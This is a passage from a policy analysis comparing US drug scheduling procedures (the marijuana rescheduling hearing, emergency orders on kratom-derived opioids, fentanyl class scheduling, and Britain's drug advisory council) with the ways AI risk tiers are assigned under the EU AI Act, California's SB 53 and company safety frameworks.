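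A member of the public can't issue an alert and can only try to persuade the panel or the Commission to act. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also file a formal complaint that its developer has broken the Act. Going to court would be difficult for campaigners in Europe too. A developer can challenge a decision addressed to it, but anyone else generally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually.

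California reviews its definitions instead of individual models. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would cover it, and whether outsiders could check this.

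This gives California a fixed date for reconsidering its tiers, which the CSA has never had. But the department can only advise the legislature. Any interested person can petition a California agency about an ordinary regulation, and the agency normally has 30 days to deny the petition in writing or schedule a hearing. That right is little use here because the definitions are in a statute. A resident who thinks a company has broken SB 53 can't sue under it either, since only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties.

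The company frameworks give outsiders the least power to seek a change of tier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no procedure that lets a scientist, customer or rival demand a new rating for a model and require the company to reply. The companies may well answer a serious critic, especially a well-known one, but they choose whom to answer and when. Outside reviewers of an Anthropic Risk Report may disagree with the company in public, but its executives still make the decision.

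Employees are better placed than outsiders to seek a change of tier. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let staff who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously, and to update them monthly on the investigation. An engineer who believes that too low a rating has put the public at risk could use this channel, but an outside biologist with the same evidence could not.

| System | Who can ask for a higher tier | Who can ask for a lower tier | Duty to reply |
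|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Substances Act | HHS or any interested party | HHS or any interested party | Yes, but with no fixed deadline |
| EU AI Act | The scientific panel, through an alert | The developer | The Commission must consider a developer's request, but need not act on an alert |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can suggest a wider definition | Anyone can suggest a narrower definition | None to individuals; the department reports to the legislature each year |
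| Company frameworks | Staff, through internal channels | Staff, through internal channels | None to outsiders |

The European arrangement partly reflects the fact that developers know far more about their models than the public does. NORML could read much of the evidence on marijuana in journals, but an outsider petitioning about an AI model would often have to rely on the developer's published tests. A right to petition would be more useful if petitioners also had some access to the evidence and received a reply while people were still using the model.

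## Who decides, and how decisions are contested

A petition or a presidential request only starts the scheduling process. HHS then evaluates the drug, the DEA or the Attorney General chooses the schedule, an administrative law judge hears objections, and a federal appeals court can review the decision. In the marijuana case that began in 2022, officials and outside groups have disputed almost all of these roles.

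### How the law divides the work

The Act makes HHS's evaluation binding on scientific and medical matters, but it doesn't specify for how long. In its April 2024 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that HHS's findings bind the DEA until formal rulemaking begins, and that afterwards the DEA owes them "significant deference" but can depart from them. Without such a cutoff, witnesses at a hearing could spend weeks disputing the findings with no chance of changing the outcome.

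It's also hard to say which matters are scientific. HHS can assess how a drug affects the heart, and the DEA knows more about how traffickers sell it. A finding that a drug has a "high" potential for abuse draws on both kinds of knowledge, and on a judgment about how much potential counts as high.

The administrative law judge works for the DEA, though federal law gives these judges some protection from agency pressure. The judge takes testimony, allows cross-examination and recommends a decision, and the parties have 20 days to file objections. The head of the DEA or the Attorney General then makes the decision. They can reject the judge's recommendation, as DEA heads did with MDMA in the 1980s and marijuana in 1989.

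Anyone with standing has 30 days to challenge the final rule in an appeals court. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so challengers often do better to attack the agency's reasoning, its reading of the law or its procedure. The court works from the agency's record and doesn't hold its own trial. A group that the DEA excludes from the hearing can still submit written comments, but it can't question witnesses, so the answers it might have got won't be in the record the judges review.

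### The hearing that never started

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | President Biden | Asked HHS and the Attorney General to review marijuana's schedule |
| August 2023 | HHS | Recommended Schedule III |
| May 2024 | Attorney General Merrick Garland | Proposed Schedule III |
| January 2025 | The DEA's administrative law judge | Cancelled the hearing eight days before testimony was due |
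| December 2025 | President Trump | Told the Attorney General to complete the rulemaking |
| April 2026 | Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche | Ended the old hearing proceedings and started new ones |
| June and July 2026 | A new administrative law judge | Heard the case over 11 days |
| September 2026 | The same judge | Paused the case after federal auditors published a report |
| November 2026 | The parties | Filed their final briefs |

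The head of the DEA normally signs scheduling proposals. Garland signed this one himself, which he was entitled to do because the Act gives the power to the Attorney General. According to the proposal, the DEA had not yet decided which schedule it thought appropriate. Kreit describes a significant divide inside the government over how to read the Act. The DEA then had to run a hearing on a rule it hadn't endorsed and argue for that rule as its official proponent.

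More than 160 people and organizations asked to take part in the case. According to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the agency's head chose 25. By mid-November 2024, five had withdrawn, were planning to give up their places, or had stopped answering the judge's orders. The judge, John Mulrooney, then made the rest show again what stake they had in the case, and removed some who couldn't.

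Two participants who favored rescheduling, the cannabis company Village Farms and the advocacy group Hemp for Victory, accused the DEA of bias against the proposal and asked Mulrooney to remove the agency as the rule's proponent. Mulrooney also criticized the DEA for failing to follow his instructions for submitting its planned testimony, conduct he called "unprecedented and astonishing", as reported in MJBizDaily's *Marijuana rescheduling judge blasts DEA for ‘unprecedented, astonishing’ behavior* (2025).

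On January 13, 2025, the judge declined to remove the DEA but let the two parties appeal that decision before the case went further. He also cancelled the hearing due to begin on January 21. Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Judge Grants Interlocutory Appeal, Cancels Cannabis Rescheduling Hearing* put the minimum delay at 90 days.

The appeal went to the DEA administrator, who would set the schedule for briefs and issue a "binding, written decision", according to Mulrooney, quoted in MJBizDaily's *Marijuana rescheduling process paused indefinitely after judge cancels hearing*. So the agency accused of bias controlled whether and when anyone ruled on the accusation. Terrance Cole, who became administrator later in 2025, had told senators that examining the marijuana proposal would be among his first priorities. But there was still no schedule for briefs when the parties filed their fifth joint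 status report in 2026, according to the cannabis news site Marijuana Moment. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to complete the rescheduling months earlier.

By then the DEA also had no administrative law judges. Its last one, Mulrooney, had announced in the agency's *Notice to the Parties* (2025) that he would retire on August 1, 2025.

In an executive order on December 18, 2025, Trump told the Attorney General to complete the move to Schedule III "in the most expeditious manner in accordance with Federal law". Four months later, Blanche decided that starting a new hearing would be quicker than finishing the old one, and terminated the old proceedings. This also ended the appeal, and nobody ruled on whether the DEA had been biased.

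The delay shows that a formal division of power can achieve little when the agency responsible for the next step doesn't take it. HHS had given its advice and the Attorney General had made his proposal, but the case stalled for fifteen months because the DEA didn't schedule a pending appeal. The executive order got the case moving again, but it also gave opponents reason to question the purpose of the hearing, because the president had named the result before any witness testified.

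### A hearing with only opponents

The new hearing opened on June 29, 2026 before Derek Julius. The DEA had chosen seven outside participants, all of whom appeared to oppose rescheduling, according to *Clearing the Haze* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. One of them, Louisiana, withdrew. The agency turned away at least some supporters of rescheduling because they hadn't shown that the proposed rule would leave them "adversely affected or aggrieved", which is how its regulations define an interested person.

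NORML, the marijuana reform group that had filed the 1972 petition, asked the DEA to reconsider. It argued that Schedule III would hurt it too, because it wants marijuana removed from the schedules. Julius announced that he would not consider motions to change the DEA's choices. NORML therefore couldn't join the 2026 proceeding as an "interested person", even though it had been able to start one in 1972 as an "interested party".

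The DEA's choice is easier to defend than it looks. The government was now arguing for Schedule III and could present the supporters' evidence itself, and hearings exist partly to let objectors test the government's case. Admitting opponents also removed one of their possible grounds for appeal.

But the selection left no outside party to argue for Schedule V or for removing marijuana from the schedules entirely. The government argued for Schedule III, and its opponents argued against any loosening. If the rule survives, groups that consider Schedule III too strict will have had no chance to cross-examine the officials who chose it.

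Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reports that a DEA lawyer told Julius at the hearing that opponents couldn't use the proceeding to challenge HHS's new test for accepted medical use. Opponents challenged it anyway. The Drug Report's *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) says the FDA official who had overseen the marijuana review acknowledged under questioning that the agency had set aside the older five-part test. The Drug Report, which opposes rescheduling, also reported that a DEA pharmacologist testified that marijuana fails the scientific tests her agency uses for medical value.

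The closing briefs suggest how much the pharmacologist's evidence mattered. The government's 50-page brief mentions her once, while the opponents' brief cites her 25 times, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026), an analysis for *High Times*, which campaigned for reform long before this case. The government spent most of its final section attacking the opposing witnesses' credibility, and quoted several of them in support of marijuana's medical use. It asked Julius to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III.

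Her testimony doesn't settle whether HHS was right, since HHS had deliberately used a different test. It does show what cross-examination can add, because without questions from hostile lawyers, the public would not have learned that one of the government's own scientists had evidence against its single official position.

### What the auditors found

While Julius was preparing his recommendation, the Government Accountability Office published a study of how the DEA and the FDA schedule drugs. It came out on September 23, 2026 and covered the years 2020 to 2025. The auditors looked at what the two agencies had done and asked officials how they did it. The main figures also appear in Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026), a blog post on the study:

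| Substances | Number |
|---|---|
| The DEA took some scheduling action | 208 |
| The law required the DEA to get an HHS evaluation | 95 |
| The DEA requested and considered that evaluation | 95 |
| The DEA had published a final decision by the study's cutoff | 84 |
| The final decision matched HHS's recommendation | 84 |

The law didn't require an HHS evaluation for the other 113, more than half of the total. Emergency orders, for example, don't need one.

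The auditors were more critical of the lack of written guidance. The DEA had no written policies or procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances, and the FDA had none for carrying out evaluations or developing recommendations. The FDA had never defined "potential for abuse" or described what makes it "high", and officials told the auditors they relied on "professional judgment". New staff learned the eight-factor analysis from colleagues.

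DEA officials replied that the law is clear and that their scientists are well qualified. The FDA said each evaluation is so individual that a written policy might not fit. Both points have some force, but experts in many fields use judgment while following written methods. An unwritten method can also change without anyone noticing as it passes from person to person.

The lack of a definition causes trouble with drugs like xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix into street drugs. Xylazine doesn't closely resemble any scheduled drug, and FDA officials named it as a case in which they had no definition to rely on. The agency took three years to answer the DEA's request for an evaluation, and the DEA still hadn't finished its own review in the spring of 2026. The auditors also found that the FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which it consults on scheduling,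 was more than forty years old and referred to offices that no longer exist.

The auditors warned that such gaps could make future decisions less consistent. *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'* (Angell, 2026) reported that the auditors called on the agencies to improve their policies, including those for evaluating substances. All the agencies agreed to the recommendations.

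The perfect record of agreement is harder to interpret. It shows that the two agencies rarely conflict openly and that the DEA has not routinely overridden the health department. But two agencies that share unwritten habits will agree whether those habits are good or bad. Many of the drugs the DEA schedules are also new synthetic compounds with no patients, doctors or companies to defend them. Marijuana wasn't among the 84 because no final rule on it existed. HHS and the DEA had also agreed in 2016 that marijuana should stay in Schedule I.

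### Two readings of the same report

Three of the opponents admitted to the case asked Julius to stop it and consider the auditors' report. NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026) identifies them as the physician Kenneth Finn, an association of drug-testing businesses, and DUID Victim Voices, which speaks for victims of drugged driving. Julius paused the proceedings on September 29, six days after the report came out.

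The opponents' strongest material came from what FDA officials told the auditors. The officials described the two-part test as "an additional framework" that "has not replaced" other ways of establishing medical use, and called FDA approval the most straightforward way. The Drug Report took this as an admission that the two-part test had never been the standard.

That reading goes too far, because HHS had presented the test in 2023 as a second way for a drug to qualify, and officials who called it additional were repeating the agency's position. Opponents have a better argument in the lack of a written rule for when staff should use which test. Without one, an agency could look at the evidence first and then pick the test that gives the answer it wants. The report doesn't show that HHS did this with marijuana, but it makes the suspicion hard to rule out.

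The DEA did not object to adding the report to the record but didn't want another round of briefs (Angell, *DEA Is OK With Including New Report In Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). The opponents wanted new testimony and access to internal documents. Julius gave each side part of what it had asked for by refusing to reopen the hearing but letting the parties file further briefs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026).

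The DEA argued in its brief that the report didn't weaken the case for rescheduling, and opponents answered that the procedural failings had damaged the effort beyond repair (Angell, 2026, *DEA Says Trump's Marijuana Rescheduling Move Isn't Weakened By Federal Watchdog Report*). The report contains no finding about cannabis (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*).

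The DEA probably has the better legal argument. An agency can make a valid rule without a staff manual if it follows the statute and explains its decision, and a court will judge the explanation for this drug, not whether the agency has a manual. But the missing standards hurt anyone arguing that the DEA has treated one drug differently from another, because it's hard to prove that an official departed from a standard when none is written down.

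The parties had filed their final briefs by November 6, 2026, when *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) described them as waiting for the judge's decision. Julius had not yet made his recommendation, more than four years after Biden's request. Once he does, the parties can object, and the Justice Department still has to issue a final rule, which someone will almost certainly challenge in court.

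### Britain dismisses its chief adviser

British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, A to C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the home secretary must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's class but doesn't have to follow its advice, so the council has less power than HHS.

In 2004 the government moved cannabis from Class B to Class C. In 2007, worried about stronger varieties and mental illness, it asked the council to look again. When the council reported in 2008, a large majority of its members thought cannabis should stay in Class C. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it back to Class B anyway, with effect from January 2009, which raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five.

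Smith wanted to err on the side of caution while the long-term effects of stronger cannabis were uncertain, and she also considered public attitudes and the needs of the police. She didn't claim that the council had misread the studies. A minister can reasonably weigh considerations like hers, and the council's scientists had no special authority to decide how cautious the country should be.

David Nutt became the council's chair in late 2008. In an article the following January, he compared ecstasy with horse riding, which he thought caused serious harm more often. A few weeks later the council recommended moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B, but the government refused. In a lecture that July, Nutt criticized the decision on cannabis and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. A research center at King's College London published the lecture in October,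 and the new home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt within days.

Johnson's reason was that Nutt couldn't be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. This argument has some merit, because a minister needs to be able to talk frankly with advisers, and a council chair who attacks decisions in public may lose the trust of the people he advises. But Nutt's position was unpaid, he had given the lecture as an academic, and most of what he said was about evidence in his own field. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

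In 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. The principles protect advisers' academic freedom. Under these principles, ministers should explain publicly why they have rejected advice on a matter of policy, and advisers should respect that ministers have other things to weigh.

The dismissal in October 2009 did not change ministers' legal power to reject the council's advice, but it showed other advisers that they might lose their posts for disagreeing publicly. People outside the government could follow the dispute because the council had published its recommendation on cannabis. If the advice had been secret, the public would have known only that the home secretary had moved cannabis to Class B.

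### Whether experts should have the last word

Many critics of the DEA want scientists to decide how drugs are scheduled. Lawrence and Pozen argue that this can't solve the whole problem, because drug policy involves questions of value that experts can't settle. A pharmacologist can estimate how many people a drug will make dependent, but scientific training doesn't help much in judging whether that harm outweighs the pain the drug relieves in others or an adult's freedom to take the risk. Nutt's scoring method has the same limit, since somebody still has to choose the weights.

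They also warn of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they oversee. In a well-known example, the FDA approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995 with a label saying that the pill's slow release was believed to make abuse less likely. Users soon learned to crush the pills. The official who had supervised the FDA's medical review later went to work for the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma. This kind of relationship makes people doubt an expert agency's independence, although these events don't prove corruption.

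Having elected officials make more of the decisions would address the concern that experts are making value judgments, but it may not reduce industry influence, since companies lobby officials and pay for their campaigns. One way to address both concerns would be to ask scientists for estimates of harm and benefit, have a politically accountable body decide in public how much harm is acceptable, and limit both groups' ties to industry. The CSA comes closest to this when HHS evaluates a drug and the Attorney General decides how to schedule it. But neither department has to separate its estimates from its value judgments, and the finding of a "high" potential for abuse contains both.

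Mason Marks, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that agencies and courts have misallocated the scheduling power that the Controlled Substances Act divides between a health department and a law enforcement department. Congress divided that power because it regarded drug use as both a medical and a social problem. Marks would first return each question to the department Congress chose for it, so the DEA would no longer set its own medical standards.

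This would probably have shortened the latest marijuana case, because by August 2023 HHS had already found an accepted medical use and the DEA disagreed. It would have done little for earlier petitioners, since HHS had also advised against their petitions. The more a decision depends on HHS, the more a drug company gains by influencing the FDA.

### Who decides on AI tiers

AI companies assign most of the AI tiers themselves, so they don't need to capture a separate body to influence those tiers. There is some division of labor within the companies, though.

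OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles Britain's drug advisory council more than it resembles HHS in its dealings with the DEA, because the group's findings don't bind OpenAI's leadership on any subject. The group's members also work for the company whose leaders they advise, so a member who publicly attacks a rating may lose a salary and shares as well as an advisory role. Nutt had a university post to return to when the government dismissed him.

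Anthropic combines the roles further, since its chief executive helps decide whether a Risk Report written by the company's own staff is good enough. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to an independent judge in any of these companies, because it can call for outside review. However, nobody outside the company can bring an objection to it.

In the European Union, a public authority, the European Commission, formally decides which models pose systemic risk, and its AI Office does the technical work. If a company's documents aren't sufficient, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It must let a developer respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The AI Office still depends on the companies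 for much of its information, and this kind of dependence tends to contribute to regulatory capture.

Outside evaluators can influence a company's decisions but don't make them. Companies have given early access to their models to government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and to research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. A bad result could have embarrassed either company, but neither institute could have blocked the release or changed a rating.

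HHS has more power than these evaluators. It can veto the Attorney General's decision to control a drug, but not a decision to loosen existing controls. A similar veto in AI would let an evaluator keep a model out of a high tier, which companies would welcome. People who worry that ratings are too low would instead want an evaluator that could stop a company from assigning a lower tier.

| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | What outsiders can read | Where outsiders can object |
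|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug schedule | HHS and an administrative law judge | The DEA or the Attorney General | HHS's evaluation, public comments, hearing transcripts and the reasons for the final rule | The hearing, if the DEA admits them, and a court, if they have standing |
| EU systemic-risk class | The AI Office and the scientific panel | The European Commission | A list of the models in the class, but little of the technical evidence | The EU's courts, mainly for the developer |
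| OpenAI rating | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The framework and the safety document for each major release | No formal route |
| Anthropic threshold | Staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy, the public Risk Report and the system card | No formal route |

Anyone who wants to challenge marijuana's schedule can read the transcripts of all 11 days of the 2026 hearing, along with the judge's orders, on the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page. A critic can compare the pharmacologist's sworn testimony with the government's brief. The final rule must address the main objections, and if it ignores a serious one, a court can send it back.

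The AI companies also publish long documents, and critics use them. Zinner could compare Anthropic's two statements about its automated-research threshold in November because both were public. But the company chooses what goes into such documents and writes them after making its decision. Outsiders don't normally see the advice executives received, any dissent from it, or drafts in which staff reached a different conclusion. Nobody can question an engineer under oath about whether the safety team agreed with the rating.

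California's SB 53 has begun to require a fuller record. When large frontier developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A member of the public who suspects a company of making such a statement can't demand the full version, but the state's attorney general could seek it in an enforcement case.

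## Emergency placement and placement of whole classes

Ordinary scheduling takes months at best, and an underground chemist can alter a drug much faster. In the early 1980s, such chemists slightly altered controlled drugs and sold the new versions legally until the government finished a rule on each one. Congress responded in 1984 with temporary scheduling, which lets the DEA ban a new substance before fully evaluating it.

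### How an emergency order works

The procedure has five steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) and the DEA's order of August 2026 on three kratom-related opioids:

1. **Letter to HHS.** The DEA tells HHS what it plans to do and has to consider the reply. HHS doesn't need to write its usual evaluation, and it can't veto the order.
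2. **Public notice.** The DEA publishes a notice of intent and waits at least 30 days. It doesn't have to hold a hearing.
3. **Finding.** The DEA must find that control is necessary to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers the history and current pattern of abuse, how widespread and serious the abuse is, and the risk to public health.
4. **Order.** The substance enters Schedule I. The DEA can't choose a milder schedule.
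5. **Expiry.** The order lasts two years. If the DEA starts ordinary proceedings in that time, it can add up to one more.

In December 2025, for example, the DEA (2025) extended an order on a substance called CUMYL-PEGACLONE just as its two years were running out.

The Act also bars courts from reviewing a temporary order. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), two people convicted of making a designer drug called Euphoria argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the system, partly because defendants can still challenge the order when prosecuted. A company that thinks the DEA is wrong must therefore either break the ban and risk prison to get a ruling, or wait for a permanent rule, which courts can review.

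Because Schedule I is the only option, the DEA doesn't have to consider medical use before issuing an emergency order. It considered medical use anyway in August 2026, and found that the three opioids failed both its own five-part test and HHS's two-part test. No new street drug is likely to pass either test. *Filter*, a magazine critical of drug prohibition, makes this point in the title of *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria. All New Drugs Do.* The only real test in an emergency case is therefore whether the DEA finds an imminent hazard.

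### Kratom in 2016 and 2026

Kratom is a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves act as a stimulant in small doses and a sedative in larger ones. Some Americans use them to manage pain or to get off stronger opioids. The main active compound is mitragynine, but the leaves also contain a little 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), which acts more strongly on the brain's opioid receptors.

At the end of August 2016, the DEA announced that it would put both compounds in Schedule I. Since mitragynine is in every kratom leaf, the order would have banned the plant. Lawyers for the American Kratom Association, which campaigns to keep kratom legal, objected in *AKA letter to DEA* (2016) that people had used natural kratom products widely for a long time. Many other people also wrote in, and the DEA withdrew its notice that October. A top federal health official also said FDA staff had relied on "embarrassingly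 poor evidence & data", according to Pain News Network's *FDA Flip Flops (Again) on Kratom*.

Manufacturers then learned to turn mitragynine into concentrated 7-OH, and 7-OH into even stronger opioids. They sold both as tablets, drinks and candy in gas stations and smoke shops. On July 1, 2026, the DEA published plans to control these products but not the kratom leaf.

| Compound | Where it comes from | Plan of July 2026 | Status on December 5, 2026 |
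|---|---|---|---|
| Mitragynine | The leaf | No control | Not controlled |
| 7-OH | Traces in the leaf; factories make it from mitragynine | Schedule I above 0.05%, or above 1 mg in a processed product | Order filed, due to take effect on December 9 |
| Mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI) | Factories make it from 7-OH; on sale since 2024 | Schedule I in any amount | In Schedule I since August 26; the December order adds a threshold |
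| MGM-15 | A derivative of 7-OH; on sale since September 2025 | Schedule I in any amount | In Schedule I since August 26 |
| MGM-16 | MGM-15 with an added fluorine atom; the DEA had not found it on sale | Schedule I in any amount | In Schedule I since August 26 |

The narrower plan won over some old opponents. In *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom*, a senior fellow at the American Kratom Association told Cara (2026) that the group was "absolutely supportive" of scheduling the synthetics. The group's support isn't surprising, since the ban would remove products that both compete with the leaf and damage its reputation.

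Emergency placement is much quicker than the nine years that marijuana petitioners waited on average, but its pace is hard to reconcile with an imminent hazard. The DEA wrote to HHS about MGPI and the two MGM compounds on December 15, 2025, and HHS replied about five weeks later that it had no objection. The order took another seven months. HHS had recommended action on some 7-OH products in July 2025, more than sixteen months before the 7-OH order was due to take effect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date for Above-Threshold 7-OH and MGPI Controls* (2026).

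The delay produced better evidence. In August 2025, the law firm Venable's *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025) counted no confirmed deaths from 7-OH alone and only 53 calls to poison centers over three months. It noted that earlier emergency orders had followed multiple deaths and many police seizures, whereas the case against 7-OH relied mainly on animal research and laboratory tests. *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids* (Diaz, 2026) reports that poison centers recorded 593 exposures to 7-OH in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026. The December order cites 169 reports to the FDA since 2023, of which 21 involved deaths, though other drugs may have contributed to some of them.

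The DEA's toxicology program had found MGPI in at least 56 overdose cases, 48 of them fatal. Finding a drug in someone's blood doesn't prove that it killed them. In a study of 51 MGPI products sold online, 71% also contained 7-OH, so investigators would often have trouble separating their effects. Still, the DEA could point to products on sale, deaths and a published case of severe withdrawal, roughly the kind of evidence the three factors call for.

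The DEA had very little such evidence for MGM-16, which is about 240 times as potent a painkiller as morphine in mice. It cited an online forum thread in which someone asked about "MGM 16 rumors" to show that people wanted to abuse the compound, and one vendor's page listing it for future sale to show that they would soon be able to. Its main argument was that banning MGM-15 alone "would create a regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit".

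The prediction is quite convincing, because MGM-15 and MGM-16 differ by a single atom and the makers of these products had already moved from 7-OH to MGPI and MGM-15 within about two years. But the Act tells the DEA to consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse, and MGM-16 had hardly any record of either. No court is likely to decide whether a forecast was enough to schedule MGM-16 unless prosecutors charge someone over it.

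### What the threshold protects

HHS wanted a number that would separate ordinary leaf from concentrated or spiked products. In July it asked for public comments on the proposed 7-OH limit, and it later extended the deadline (*Temporary Placement of 7-Hydroxymitragynine Above a Specified Threshold in Schedule I*, 2026). In October the DEA issued new notices with a different formula, which the December order uses.

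Under the new formula, a solid product is in Schedule I if it contains more than 1 milligram of 7-OH and MGPI combined per gram. The limit for liquids is 1 milligram per milliliter. A product is also in Schedule I if it has less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI combined.

The four products below are invented, and none of them contains MGPI.

| Product | 7-OH | Mitragynine | July formula | December formula |
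|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gram tablet | 15 mg | None | Schedule I | Schedule I |
| 50 ml drink | 20 mg | None | Schedule I, because it has more than 1 mg | Schedule I, because of the ratio |
| 50 ml drink with added mitragynine | 20 mg | 2,000 mg | Schedule I, because it has more than 1 mg | Not controlled |
| 5 g of dried leaf | 1 mg | 75 mg | Not controlled | Schedule I, because of the ratio |

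A limit on concentration alone would be easy to evade. A seller could dissolve 20 milligrams of 7-OH in enough liquid to bring each milliliter under the limit, and a customer who drank the whole bottle would still get all 20 milligrams. In July the DEA blocked this with the 1-milligram cap on each processed product. A seller could have stayed under that cap by putting slightly less than a milligram in each of 20 large pills and selling them in one bag.

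The ratio test in the December formula blocks both routes, because diluting or dividing a product doesn't change its proportions. The remaining way to pass the test is to add mitragynine, as in the third row. That drink contains as much mitragynine as 133 grams of the leaf in the last row, so it would be expensive to make and might well be unpleasant to drink. It would be more practical to sell strong extracts of mitragynine itself, which the order doesn't limit and which the body partly converts into 7-OH, or to find a new derivative that the DEA hasn't named.

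The ratio test may also catch some of the leaf it is meant to protect. The DEA says 7-OH generally makes up less than 2% of the leaf's alkaloids, the group of compounds that includes mitragynine, and Cara puts the figure at around 2%. If 7-OH is 2% of the alkaloids, mitragynine is at most 98%, so the ratio is at most 49 to 1. To reach 100 to 1, 7-OH must be below about 1%. Much of the leaf on sale may meet that limit, but a seller would have to test each batch to know.

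MGPI caused a similar problem. The August order banned it in any amount, on the understanding that the plant didn't contain it. Scientists weren't sure of this, and the Justice Department promised in a press release not to pursue sellers of ordinary leaf over incidental traces. The promise wasn't in the order and didn't create a legal exemption. The American Kratom Association sued the next day, according to Rivas (2026) in *Missouri kratom company destroys $10M in products after DEA crackdown*. It asked a federal judge to confirm that the ban didn't cover natural traces, but didn't try to overturn the ban itself. By October HHS had seen further evidence that traces of MGPI might occur in some leaf products, and recommended including it in the new threshold.

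The New York Times reported that the administration had retreated after industry lobbying and political donations, and quoted researchers who considered the new limits too permissive. HHS replied that it had relied on science. *Kratom group seeks correction of Times report on DEA opioid proposal* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, reported that the kratom association demanded a correction because it thought the Times had overlooked how the ratio test and the combined limit strengthened the rule.

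Each side is partly right. The new rule doubles the concentration limit for solids to 0.1% and removes the cap of 1 milligram per product. But a spiked drink with little mitragynine is still illegal, and for leaf with an unusual balance of alkaloids, the new rule is stricter than the July plan. The DEA also warned in its notice that neither agency had found the compounds safe below the threshold, which only marks where Schedule I begins.

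An emergency order can do harm even if it is temporary. CBD American Shaman, a Kansas City company whose owner says it makes most of the country's MGPI products, told Rivas that it had destroyed about $10 million worth of stock. Christopher McCurdy, a pharmacy professor at the University of Florida who studies these compounds, agreed that gas stations shouldn't sell them, but he opposed Schedule I. He expects that sellers will stop disclosing ingredients and that research on the compounds will become much harder. The DEA couldn't meet his objection by choosing a lower schedule, because a temporary order can only use Schedule I.

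### Fentanyl by chemical structure

With kratom, the DEA added one compound that it expected sellers to try next. With fentanyl, it tried to cover all of them. Chemists can alter fentanyl in many places and often still have a strong opioid, and in the mid-2010s a new version tended to appear soon after the DEA had banned the last. In February 2018 the agency issued a temporary order on "fentanyl-related substances", a class it defined by chemical structure. Leaving aside drugs that were already in a schedule or had FDA clearance, a substance belongs to the class if a chemist could get to it from fentanyl by one or more of these changes:

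1. replacing the ring at one end of the molecule with a different single ring;
2. attaching one of a list of small chemical groups to that end;
3. attaching a group from a similar list to the ring in the middle;
4. replacing the ring at the other end with a different aromatic ring (a particularly stable kind);
5. replacing the short carbon chain next to it with another of the same general type.

The number of members grows quickly because the changes can be combined. Suppose a chemist could make each of the five changes in only four ways, or leave that part of the molecule alone. That gives five options for each change, or 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 molecules, including fentanyl itself. The real lists of options are longer, though some combinations would be impossible to make.

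The DEA could temporarily control thousands of chemicals at once because a temporary order requires few findings. Permanent control would have required findings on abuse, medical use and safety, but nobody knew what many of these substances did, and some had never been made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025), this is probably why the DEA never began ordinary proceedings for the class. It continued to work through individual members, acting on nine in December 2023 and seven more in September 2025, a rate at which the whole class would take centuries.

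The order was due to expire in February 2020. Congress extended it that month, and then several more times. The HALT Fentanyl Act became law in July 2025, after the temporary ban had lasted more than seven years, and placed the whole class in Schedule I permanently. Congress could do this when the DEA couldn't because Congress doesn't have to make the findings that the Controlled Substances Act requires.

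The argument for controlling a whole class is speed. If the government has to test each variant before banning it, sellers can always stay one variant ahead, and people die while testing is under way. Prosecutors already had a law against close copies of controlled drugs, but it requires them to prove in each case that the copy is substantially similar, and experts disagree about what that means. A chemist can check a sample against a structural definition, and a seller can know in advance that a new molecule is illegal. The GAO reported in 2021 that police encounters with new fentanyl variants had fallen sharply since the 2018 order.

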